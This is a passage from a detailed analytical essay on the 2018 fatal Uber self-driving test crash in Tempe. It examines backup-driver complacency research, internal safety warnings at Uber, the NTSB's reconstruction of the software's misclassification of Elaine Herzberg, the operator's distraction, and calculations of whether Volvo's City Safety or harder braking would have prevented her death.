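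Trust of this kind can develop quickly. In the experiment described in *Do you trust me?*, a hidden experimenter in the back seat helped imitate an automated car on public roads. After a couple of hours, most of the people in the driver's seat did not intervene when a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved around it. They were right not to, but they were already relying on the car in an emergency. By comparison, Vasquez had 152 hours of experience with Uber's system.

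A recent experiment by Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, comes closer to her situation. It put 22 people in a driving simulator for five 25-minute city commutes over 9 to 13 days. The simulated car steered and braked by itself and handled traffic lights and pedestrians without error. Before every drive, the experimenters reminded participants to monitor it. A camera tracked their eyes, and an alarm went off if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time or for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period.

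About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car headed for a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning. At 30 km/h (19 mph), participants had 5.8 seconds from the start of the failure to a collision. Eight acted only in the last 1.5 seconds or too late, and two hit the barrier. The timings happen to resemble those in Tempe, where Uber's software had also been driving for about 19 minutes and its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, though the Uber car was travelling more than twice as fast.

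The participants, mostly young men, were in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. They had been told to make themselves comfortable and had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. They were not trained or paid to watch. The car failed only in the fifth drive, so the experiment cannot show whether the same people would have reacted faster on the first day. It does show that some people can be unready after less than two hours of good automated driving, even with a reminder to pay attention that is backed by an alarm.

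Vasquez still chose to look at a phone, which plenty of people who supervise machines do not do. But Uber had to consider how many of its several hundred drivers would eventually look away. Research available well before 2018 indicated that more than a few would, as did the company's own disciplinary records.

### What keeps drivers watching

Nkusi and colleagues ran a second study on the same route with 23 other people. This time the car gave up control five times in each drive, with four seconds' notice, in situations such as heavy rain or a difficult left turn. These participants trusted the car less and looked more often at its status display. Long looks away from the road had seemed to become more common from drive to drive in the first study, but they changed little in the second. Nkusi and colleagues concluded that the announced handovers kept people monitoring and improved their responses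 when the car failed.

Part of the difference may have come from the participants, since the second group already trusted the car less before its first drive. The researchers also did not test the trend in long glances statistically. But the conclusion fits what Gerdes told CityLab about an early form of cruise control that could not detect stationary vehicles. Drivers stayed alert with it because they had to step in so often.

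The benefit may not last, so a backup driver who had a fright in January would not necessarily be more watchful in March. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people use a simulated car that let them do other things until they had to take over. Participants monitored the automation more as soon as it failed, and less as soon as the failure ended. Their trust also fell, then recovered completely.

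By one account, Uber's drivers were often reminded of the software's limits. Smart Cities Dive reported an internal estimate from March 2018 that they were having to take control every one to three miles. That would mean between about four and eleven takeovers on each circuit of the Tempe loop, which is hard to reconcile with the former driver's memory of an hour or two without any. The estimate may have covered all of Uber's routes, including some that the software had driven less often. Many takeovers also involved no danger, which is why the tablet had a separate icon for them. A driver who has to take over when the car hesitates at a junction may still trust it not to hit anyone.

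Cameras that track the driver's eyes are the most direct remedy. Raj Rajkumar, who led research on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested them to CityLab within days of the crash, and Uber installed such a system before it resumed testing. The Munich experiments suggest that their benefit is limited. With the alarms working, participants in both studies still looked away from the road about a fifth of the time, and an alarm cannot detect whether a person facing the road has understood what is happening there.

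An alarm's usefulness would also have depended on its threshold. Vasquez's last look down lasted about five seconds, so an alarm set to five seconds would have sounded at about the time she looked up anyway. It could have helped more earlier, by interrupting dozens of previous glances. If it also notified a supervisor, it could have revealed her habit before the night of the crash.

### Warnings inside Uber

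Some employees objected to the change when Uber made it. According to Business Insider, a backup driver wrote to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, with concerns about working alone. A former engineer who knew the driver programme said drivers felt they were driving in circles and that their feedback changed nothing. Managers also had some indication that the shifts were tiring. In February 2018, Uber ATG sent supervisors a memo reminding them that drivers who felt fatigued could go home without being punished. The NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was tired on the night of the crash.

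Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, sent the most detailed warning on 13 March 2018, five days before Herzberg's death. The 890-word email went to seven executives and lawyers, including Meyhofer and Jon Thomason, the vice-president of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made it public nine months later. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the backup driver or the technology.

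Miller criticized the drivers' managers as well as the drivers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes him as writing that several drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained". He also wrote that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. Uber's retraining of nine drivers after phone violations lends this some support, although the NTSB does not state whether any of them offended twice. Miller also cited accidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

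Some of Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's official record. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the fleet should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Damage every other day would be about 14 cases in a month. Uber's list of 37 incidents for the NTSB covers a year and a half, and the test car hit something in only two of them. The list leaves out cars that a person was driving, so Miller may have included scrapes from manual driving. Uber may also not have logged minor damage as an incident. Either way, the official list probably understates how often something went wrong with the test cars.

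Miller also asked Uber to put a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Uber could have done this without hiring anyone or building anything, by pairing the drivers it already had and running half as many cars. It would have lost the extra mileage it had gained from the October change.

The executives did not need new research to judge Miller's proposal, because their cars had carried two people until five months earlier. But the crash came only five days after his email, which is a short time for a large organization to act. Vasquez was still working alone on 18 March. Uber ATG took up Miller's concerns in its safety review after the crash.

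## March to June 2018: the last six seconds and the first explanations

Five days after Miller's email, Vasquez was on her second lap of the Tempe loop when the car's radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, at roughly 100 metres, near the limit of its range. The software reported no faults during the trip, but for about four seconds after the sensors detected her, it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

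The NTSB reconstructed those seconds from data and a playback that Uber supplied. Uber's software gave Herzberg the labels below. "Other" means an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the left lane | None |
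| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | Software plans to slow for a turn ahead |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second pause begins |
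| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Pause ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Vasquez brakes |

The car slowed by more than 5 mph before it hit Herzberg. Until at least the last 0.2 seconds, it was slowing only because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

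### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was what that type of object usually does in that place. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, it was driving along the lane. The tracking history consisted of the positions where the sensors had already detected the object.

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, so her past positions should have helped predict her path. The NTSB's positions and lane widths imply that she covered about 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. A prediction made then, assuming she kept the same pace, would have had her entering the car's lane about 1.4 seconds before impact. The software first registered her as partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds, so the prediction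 would have been nearly right and available more than two seconds sooner.

The software could not make this prediction reliably because it discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label. The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed at the first detection. When the lidar then detected her, the software labelled her "other" and treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. It relabelled her several more times over the next four seconds, each time discarding her earlier positions.

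The label "other" caused a separate problem because the software assigned no goal to unknown objects. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The software classified Herzberg as "other" for one second after the lidar first detected her. She walked about five feet in that second, while the software predicted that she would stay in the turn lanes near the median.

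Lost history explains only part of the failure. The software labelled her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB's timeline, which lists only changes, shows no new label until 1.5 seconds. During that time she moved more than five feet sideways and the software was keeping her history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Apparently the software's assumption that a bicycle follows its lane outweighed about a second of evidence that she was crossing it.

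At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as "other" again and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking towards that side, so the plan would have worked only if she had been standing still, and it failed within 0.3 seconds.

The software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its prediction was still wrong. It had again classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, with no tracking history, and predicted that the bicycle would travel along the car's lane. The alarm was correct because of where she already was, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road.

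Uber's software might have predicted Herzberg's path better if it had labelled her a pedestrian instead of a bicycle or vehicle, because it would not have assumed that she was following a lane. Its designers had not given pedestrians outside crosswalks a goal of crossing. But according to the NTSB's technical report on the automation, the software could still predict such a person's path from their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept detecting them as a pedestrian.

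The NTSB says the software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. That is hard to reconcile with its own account that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them a goal. The bicycle may have confused the classification, since a person walking beside one has an unusual outline. The published reports don't establish which explanation is correct.

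### What Vasquez was looking at

Vasquez looked down for the last time about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about one second before impact. The software made all its mistakes about Herzberg's path, up to the start of the emergency, while Vasquez was looking down.

The glance was typical of that trip. The NTSB timed Vasquez's eye movements using video from the camera facing her. The car was moving for 31.5 of its almost 39 minutes on public roads, and she spent 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. On her first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph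 to travel about a third of a mile.

Police timed her last glance slightly differently. They found that she looked up only half a second before impact, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). Either way, she had almost no time to react.

The evidence about what she was looking at is less direct. While the car was still in Uber's garage, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of view. Tempe police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that her account had streamed a programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. The crash happened at 9:58. KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster, reported that the programme was the singing competition "The Voice".

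In her emergency call, quoted in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Vasquez said she had hit a bicyclist and that "they shot out in the street". Later that night she told an officer that she had seen Herzberg only "right at impact". She told NTSB investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet that displayed information from Uber's software. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had used neither until she called for help.

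Uber's data contradict what she said about the tablet, which recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes and displayed nothing that required any. She could have been glancing at its map, but the NTSB placed her gaze lower, at the bottom of the console. Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018) pointed out that the Hulu records contradict her statement that neither phone was in use. The records establish that the programme was playing, but not that she was watching it.

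After prosecutors charged Vasquez, her lawyers built their case on that gap. In their 2021 *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison argued that the police had confused her two phones. Her work phone had a black case and her personal phone a gold one. The lawyers said that the phone she put by her right knee in the video was her work phone, which did not have the Hulu app. They said her personal phone was on the passenger seat, playing the programme's sound through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed. They pointed out that after the crash she reached towards that seat and made her calls on her personal phone.

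The lawyers said she kept looking down to check Slack, a workplace messaging app. They said Uber required its backup drivers to follow messages from headquarters while the car was moving and reprimanded those who did not respond promptly.

If the lawyers identified the phones correctly, this account fits the video and the Hulu records better than the simple story of a driver watching television. But 26.5 seconds is a long time to spend reading a chat message, and the account contradicts what Vasquez told the NTSB in 2018. She said then that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been attending to the tablet. The NTSB also concluded that the phone in the console was her personal one, though the lawyers say it relied on the police for this.

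According to Kratter and Morrison's *Demand For Dismissal* (2022), a detective told the grand jury that he had counted at least 166 looks towards her right knee and had sometimes seen her smile or laugh while looking there. You would expect this from someone watching a show, but someone listening to one or reading a colleague's joke might laugh too.

The times of that night's Slack messages would be much better evidence. If her glances tended to follow new messages, the lawyers were probably right. Their argument about the phones doesn't include those times, and they believed that the software police used in 2018 to extract data from the phones could not detect Slack messages. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reports that a judge denied their motion. But the motion concerned whether the grand jury had heard the evidence fairly, so its denial doesn't establish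 which phone she was looking at.

Whether Vasquez, the backup driver, was watching a singer or reading a work message matters more for judging her and Uber than for explaining the crash, because Herzberg was in equal danger either way. If Uber did require its drivers to follow Slack on the road, it was giving them a reason to look away, even though they were its last working safeguard and it was telling them not to use their phones.

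### From "difficult to avoid" to "entirely avoidable"

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first official explanation in interviews with two newspapers. Phoenix New Times later observed that her department had only just begun to investigate. Moir said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway". She added that charges against Vasquez were possible. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, reported her view that the company was probably not at fault and that the video potentially shifted the blame to Herzberg.

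Moir was partly relying on Vasquez's account. Planetizen's *Tempe Police Chief* quotes Moir as saying that, for the driver, it was "like a flash, the person walked out in front of them", and that the first warning was the sound of the collision. This may be an honest description of what a person sees after looking up a second before impact, but it doesn't match what Herzberg did. She had been on the road for more than five seconds and had crossed the turn lanes and an entire traffic lane before she reached the car's lane.

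The shadows could not excuse the failure of Uber's software either, because lidar and radar work in the dark and both had detected her while she was still near the median.

On 21 March, Tempe police released video from the car. Fortune (2018) noted that day that it raised doubts about the suggestion that Herzberg had darted into traffic. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) accused the police of having "rushed to absolve Uber and blame the victim", and said they often responded this way after drivers killed pedestrians.

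But the footage also made the chief's other point, about the darkness, look stronger than it was. In the recordings from the car's forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, beginning with her white shoes. A viewer could reasonably conclude that even an attentive driver would have had two seconds at most. The NTSB warned that the dashboard camera's recording was unlikely to match what a person in the car could have seen, because of the camera's resolution and lens quality. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested.

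On 22 March, with NTSB investigators watching, police tested how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at several points along her likely path. Another officer drove the Volvo involved in the crash towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her at the edge of the turn lane from 637 feet away, which a car at 45 mph covers in nearly ten seconds.

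That figure is a maximum because the officer in the car was moving slowly and knew that somebody would be standing there. It does not measure when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, but the test does show that she was visible before the last two seconds. The NTSB also worked out the line of sight from the positions of the car and Herzberg, and found that nothing would have blocked Vasquez's view of her from the moment the radar first detected her.

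Herzberg's conduct was also part of the early explanations, and the NTSB did not dismiss it. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. Her bicycle had no side reflectors, and its headlight pointed across the road, away from the approaching car. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment. The agency could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

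The median had X-shaped brickwork that looked like a footpath and led people towards a place where they were not allowed to cross. Tempe later replaced the brickwork with rocks.

By June the police had reversed their view. On the 21st, in response to a public records request, they released a 318-page report that called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to The Star's *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018). KTAR quoted the report as concluding that the crash "would not have occurred" if Vasquez had been monitoring the car and the road and had not been distracted.

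The reversal is understandable. In March, Moir had the video and the driver's first account. By June, her department also had the streaming records, a detailed review of Vasquez's behaviour and the visibility test. Any one of these three additions would have been reason to drop the claim that the crash was hard to avoid.

In March the police thought that no driver, human or automated, could easily have avoided Herzberg, but by June they thought that Vasquez could have if she had been watching. Neither conclusion gives the car's brakes any role in the crash. The June conclusion identifies only one change that might have prevented it, and leaves open whether Uber's software, or the Volvo system that Uber had switched off, could also have done so.

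### The preliminary report and the final one

The NTSB had raised that question a month earlier, in its preliminary report of 24 May. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* was among the articles that quoted the report's passage on emergency braking. The NTSB warned that later work might correct the report, and the final version, published in late 2019, differed on several points.

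| Subject | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44 mph |
| Software recognizes an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What counted as an emergency | Braking above 6.5 metres per second squared | Braking above 7 metres per second squared, or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed |
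| Software's response | Emergency braking "not enabled" | A one-second pause, then gradual slowing |
| Alert to the driver | None by design | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Lighting | Herzberg crossed where streetlights did not shine directly | Streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her |
| Phones | Vasquez's statement that neither was in use | Her account was streaming throughout the trip |

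The small differences in timing change little, but the early remark about lighting mattered more because it seemed to support the police chief's comment about shadows when the public had only the dark video to go by.

In the preliminary report, the phrase "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" referred to Uber's own software, but many news reports applied it to Volvo's City Safety, and the mistake persisted. Kratter and Morrison's 2021 motion still said that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking to give passengers a smoother ride, even though they had attached the NTSB's final report to it.

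The error makes Uber appear to have switched off a working safeguard because its abrupt braking was a nuisance, rather than to have left a technical conflict unsolved. It is also unfair to Volvo, because it implies that City Safety was the system behaving erratically, and the NTSB reports no such behaviour.

Vasquez's lawyers wrote that she did not know that City Safety was off or that Uber's software would not brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision. Her training covered the limitations of Uber's system, but the NTSB's description of that training does not mention Volvo's system, so the claim about City Safety is at least plausible. A backup driver who believed that Volvo's emergency braking was still on would have had another reason to think it was safe to look away briefly.

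The preliminary report's statement that the system "is not designed to alert the operator" was too broad. The system was not designed to alert the operator when the one-second pause began, but it did sound an alert when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

This correction makes Uber's design look slightly better, but it made no practical difference to Herzberg. The car covered about 12 feet in those 0.2 seconds. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert began, probably too soon to be reacting to the sound. By the NTSB's timing, she had been looking at the road for most of a second, so she was more likely reacting to seeing Herzberg.

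Sounding the alert at the start of the pause would not have helped much either, because Vasquez looked up at almost the same moment. A useful warning had to come while she was still looking down, but Uber's software had not yet predicted a collision then and so could not give one. City Safety's collision warning did not depend on that software's labels or predictions, but it was off.

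## What tests and calculations say would have prevented the death

The car could have missed Herzberg without stopping, because she had nearly crossed its path. She needed only another 2.1 feet to get past the Volvo, according to police calculations reported in Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. Those calculations imply that she was walking at about 4.6 feet per second, while Marc Green's human-factors review of the crash, *Death By Uber 1*, put her speed at 6.3. At either speed she would have covered the 2.1 feet in less than half a second, so a car that arrived half a second later might have passed behind her.

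Both tyres of her bicycle left marks on the bumper, so it stretched across the front of the car. A car arriving half a second later might have missed her but still hit the back wheel, which would probably have been a much less serious accident.

Braking could therefore help in two ways: by making an impact slower, and by giving Herzberg time to get out of the way.

### Volvo's City Safety

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, and the NTSB published the results. Based on video from the car's forward-facing cameras, Volvo made 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and crossing angle. In every version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the driver did nothing.

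City Safety detected that she was on a collision course when the car was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. At 10 mph, a car has about a fifteenth of the energy it has at 39 mph, the speed of the real impact.

In the 17 misses, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way. According to the NTSB's figures, the car was about 26 metres from her path 1.4 seconds before impact. Suppose City Safety had then braked at 0.92 g, the average that police thought possible on that road, and stopped braking once it had cut the car's speed by 28 mph, its official maximum reduction for a pedestrian. The car would have continued at about 16 mph and reached her path roughly 1.1 seconds later than it did, giving her time to walk another five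 to seven feet.

The three slow impacts are harder to reconcile with Volvo's specification. The car was traveling at about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began, so it had to lose more than 33 mph to hit at below 10 mph. Volvo's stated maximum speed reduction was 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, which would have left an impact speed of about 14 to 16 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference.

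Track tests suggest that the stated maximum was cautious. Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme, tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of driver assistance. At speeds up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path, so it must either have lost more than 28 mph or slowed enough for the dummy to get clear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, also tested an XC90 at 35 mph and reported in *Reality check* (2018) that it was "extremely capable" of avoiding a pedestrian.

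Those tests were run at lower speeds than the Uber car's, which was slightly above City Safety's 43 mph limit for responding to pedestrians. The car was going 44.6 mph when the simulated warning sounded and 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began. If City Safety did not work at all above 43 mph, it could not have acted until about 1.1 seconds before impact, when the car dropped below that speed as it slowed for the turn. Immediate full braking could still have almost stopped the car by the time it reached her, but the warning would have come too late to be of much use.

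The best evidence on this point comes from Thatcham Research, a British car safety testing centre. On a closed course, it drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Uber car's speed towards a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. According to IIHS, the test was in the dark. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB's report doesn't give the number of runs or the impact speeds, so Thatcham's test supports Volvo's general conclusion but not its figure of 17 out of 20.

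Thatcham's result also partly addresses the simulation's other main weakness, Volvo's assumption of ideal sensors. In the simulation, City Safety recognized Herzberg as soon as she was fully within range, about 2.6 seconds before impact. A real camera might have taken longer to recognize a woman in dark clothes beside a bicycle. But the simulated braking began 1.2 seconds after recognition, so recognition could have come a second late without delaying the brakes, and would mainly have affected the warning.

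The 17 misses also depended on Herzberg continuing to walk at the same pace. The real video shows her looking over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before impact. If she had stopped in surprise, some of the simulated misses would have become slow collisions. Volvo also chose the 20 versions to cover a range of possible walks. For both reasons, 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of a miss.

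Volvo had an interest in the result, though other organizations ran the track tests. But they all used standard Volvos. Uber's car had extra radars that could interfere with City Safety's radar, and the NTSB cites no test of City Safety in that car. If Uber had left the system on in March 2018, it might have worked less well than in the simulation.

When City Safety would have started braking, Uber's software was planning to steer past Herzberg on the right, so the two systems could have conflicted. No one had settled which system's brake commands would take priority. The simulation therefore shows roughly what City Safety could have done if Uber and Volvo had first made the two systems compatible, as they did after the crash.

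IIHS's chief research officer, David Zuby, was not entirely consistent about how much City Safety would have achieved. He said in *Reality check* that the system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash", but on the day it came out he told Claims Journal (2018) only that it was "possible" that the death would not have occurred. The more cautious statement is better supported, since a slower impact can still kill. This kind of braking is still imperfect today. IIHS's *2026 Volvo XC90* page gives the current model's pedestrian system the second-highest of four grades.

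### The warning Vasquez did not get

City Safety's warning would have sounded 1.5 seconds before Vasquez looked up on her own. Volvo's simulation did not include any reaction from her, so the benefit of the warning would have added to that of the automatic braking.

If City Safety had only warned the operator, without braking, the outcome would have depended on how quickly she responded. Assuming she braked at 0.92 g, the car would have stopped about seven metres short of Herzberg's path if she had taken one second to look up and brake. If she had taken a second and a half, the car would have reached that path at about 12 mph, and Herzberg might just have been clear of it by then. At two seconds, the car would have hit her at about 30 mph. These are rough calculations from the NTSB's speeds, and they ignore the time that brakes take to build up force.

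Vasquez would probably have taken longer than one second to react. IIHS treats one second as the best case for a driver, and Vasquez was looking down at the console. She also told police, according to Phoenix New Times, that she had been riding without her hands on the wheel or her feet on the pedals. The warning alone might have made the crash less severe, but there is little reason to think she would have avoided it.

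### Harder braking by Uber's software

City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. Much of the difference between a probable miss and a 39 mph impact therefore comes from what each system could do after detecting an imminent collision.

The NTSB published no estimate of what Uber's software could have achieved by braking harder, but a rough one can be calculated from its data. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from Herzberg's path, based on the distance it covered after that. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared) is just under 21 metres.

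The same method gives the results below for other limits. The calculations assume that the software began braking without its one-second pause and that the brakes responded instantly.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg's path | Delay compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once | Stops just short | – |
| 0.71 g at once | About 18 mph | 0.4 seconds |
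| Up to 0.71 g, with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph | 0.2 seconds |
| Up to 0.71 g, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| What happened | 39 mph | – |

Uber raised its jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed after the crash.

The limit on jerk did far more harm than the limit on braking force. With jerk held to 5 m/s³, the car would have reached Herzberg before the brakes had built up to 0.71 g, so raising the permitted force from 0.71 g to 0.92 g would have made no difference unless Uber had also let the braking build up faster.

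The figure of 35 mph is slightly too high because the car was already slowing gently for its turn. If the braking had built up from that level instead of from zero, the impact speed would have been a little over 30 mph. The figure for 0.92 g is too optimistic, because a brake lag of a fifth of a second would have used up almost four metres, and the car would have reached the pedestrian at about 14 mph instead of stopping.

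Braking at 0.71 g without a jerk limit, the car would have reached the point of impact 0.4 seconds later than it did. By the police's figures, Herzberg needed almost exactly that long to get clear. The data are not precise enough to tell whether the car would have narrowly missed her or hit her at 18 mph. A collision at that speed would have had about a fifth of the energy of the real one.

Removing only one of Uber's restrictions could also have achieved very little. Without the one-second pause, the software would have calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and it would have slowed the car gradually. If Uber had allowed mitigation braking but kept the pause, that braking would have started less than four metres before impact, and the jerk limit would have kept it weak.

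If Uber had raised both limits to what the car could physically do, a stop in 21 metres would no longer have counted as an emergency, and the software could have started it without a pause. But the software could also have braked just as hard for a hazard that did not exist, which Uber was trying to prevent.

### Earlier recognition

Much gentler braking would have been enough if the software had detected sooner that Herzberg was crossing. After the crash, Uber ran the sensor data from that night through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber said the new version identified her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

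Four seconds before impact the car was about 76 metres away, so it could have stopped by braking at 0.27 g, only a little harder than for an ordinary red light. None of the restrictions on emergency braking would have applied.

It is less clear whether the new software would have recognized a similar pedestrian on another night. Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they changed the software, and a program that handles a case its designers have just studied may still fail on the next one. The NTSB attributes the rerun result to Uber and describes no independent check. The September version also included changes beyond path prediction and emergency braking, so the rerun does not show which changes made the difference.

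City Safety was already in the car in March 2018, but the improved software used in the rerun was not. The rerun shows that the problem could be solved with the sensors Uber had. Unlike the City Safety tests, it does not suggest that Uber had a solution available and declined to use it.

Zuby suggested the simpler measure of slowing the car as soon as its sensors detected something in the road. That would have given Uber's software more time to identify Herzberg and given her more time to finish crossing. Very little slowing would have been needed, since averaging about 3 mph less over the last five seconds would have delayed the car by 0.4 seconds. But a car that slowed for every object its software could not identify would slow very often, and nobody has estimated how often Uber's would have.

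### An attentive driver

Herzberg was in plain view for longer than the dark dashboard video suggested, so the NTSB calculated how much time an attentive driver would have had. It assumed that such a driver would notice her later than the radar detected her, because the car was still finishing a curve when the radar did so, and drivers on a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road ahead was straight, Herzberg had just entered the next lane, and the car was 243 feet from the point of impact.

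The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section of road, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar first detecting the pedestrian. It summarized this as 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond.

These figures appear to contain a mistake. A footnote gives the time needed to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g as 2.1 seconds. Subtracting that from 5.6 seconds, the time between first detection and impact, gives exactly 3.5, and subtracting it from 3.9 gives almost 1.9. But the car would have reached Herzberg in 5.6 or 3.9 seconds only if it hardly slowed down. A car braking to a stop covers about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so the driver could have started braking later than the NTSB's method implies.

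Calculating by distance avoids the problem. Stopping from 44 mph at 0.92 g takes about 70 feet. That leaves the driver 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, to react from the start of the straight, and 4.3 seconds from the radar's first detection at 350 feet.

The correction strengthens the NTSB's conclusion. Even a driver who braked at 0.5 g, less than the car could manage, would have had about 1.8 seconds after the curve to notice Herzberg and start braking. Someone who braked too late to stop might still have slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way.

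Other estimates of the driver's chances differ mainly because they assume different sight distances. IIHS used the dashboard video, in which Herzberg appears about 80 feet before impact. It assumed a one-second reaction at 40 mph, during which the car would travel about 60 feet, and concluded that even an alert driver would have hit her at about 30 mph. That estimate was reasonable in August 2018 if the video fairly showed what a person could see, but the NTSB later concluded that the video did not.

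IIHS also rated the XC90's headlights poor and said good ones would have lit twice as much of the road. Better headlights would have made less difference if the NTSB was right that the streetlights alone lit her path well enough.

Tempe police based their calculations on a distance of 143 feet, from which they thought 85% of motorists could have seen Herzberg. Newspapers reported two incompatible results from these calculations. Phoenix New Times wrote that braking would have given Herzberg an extra 0.57 seconds, in which she would have walked 2.64 feet and just cleared the car. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) reported that an attentive driver could have reacted at 143 feet and stopped about 42.6 feet short of her, in which case she would not have needed the extra time.

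The first result makes more sense if the driver first sees Herzberg at 143 feet. A delay of 0.57 seconds fits a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to start braking if the car was doing 44 mph, or 1.5 seconds if it was doing 40 mph. To stop 42.6 feet short from 44 mph, braking at 0.92 g, the driver would have to react in about half a second. The police may have meant that the driver would have seen her earlier and already been braking at 143 feet.

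The margin in the first result is only about half a foot, which is far too narrow to prove that the crash was avoidable, especially since it doesn't account for the bicycle's length. The NTSB's analysis is much stronger evidence that the crash could have been avoided.

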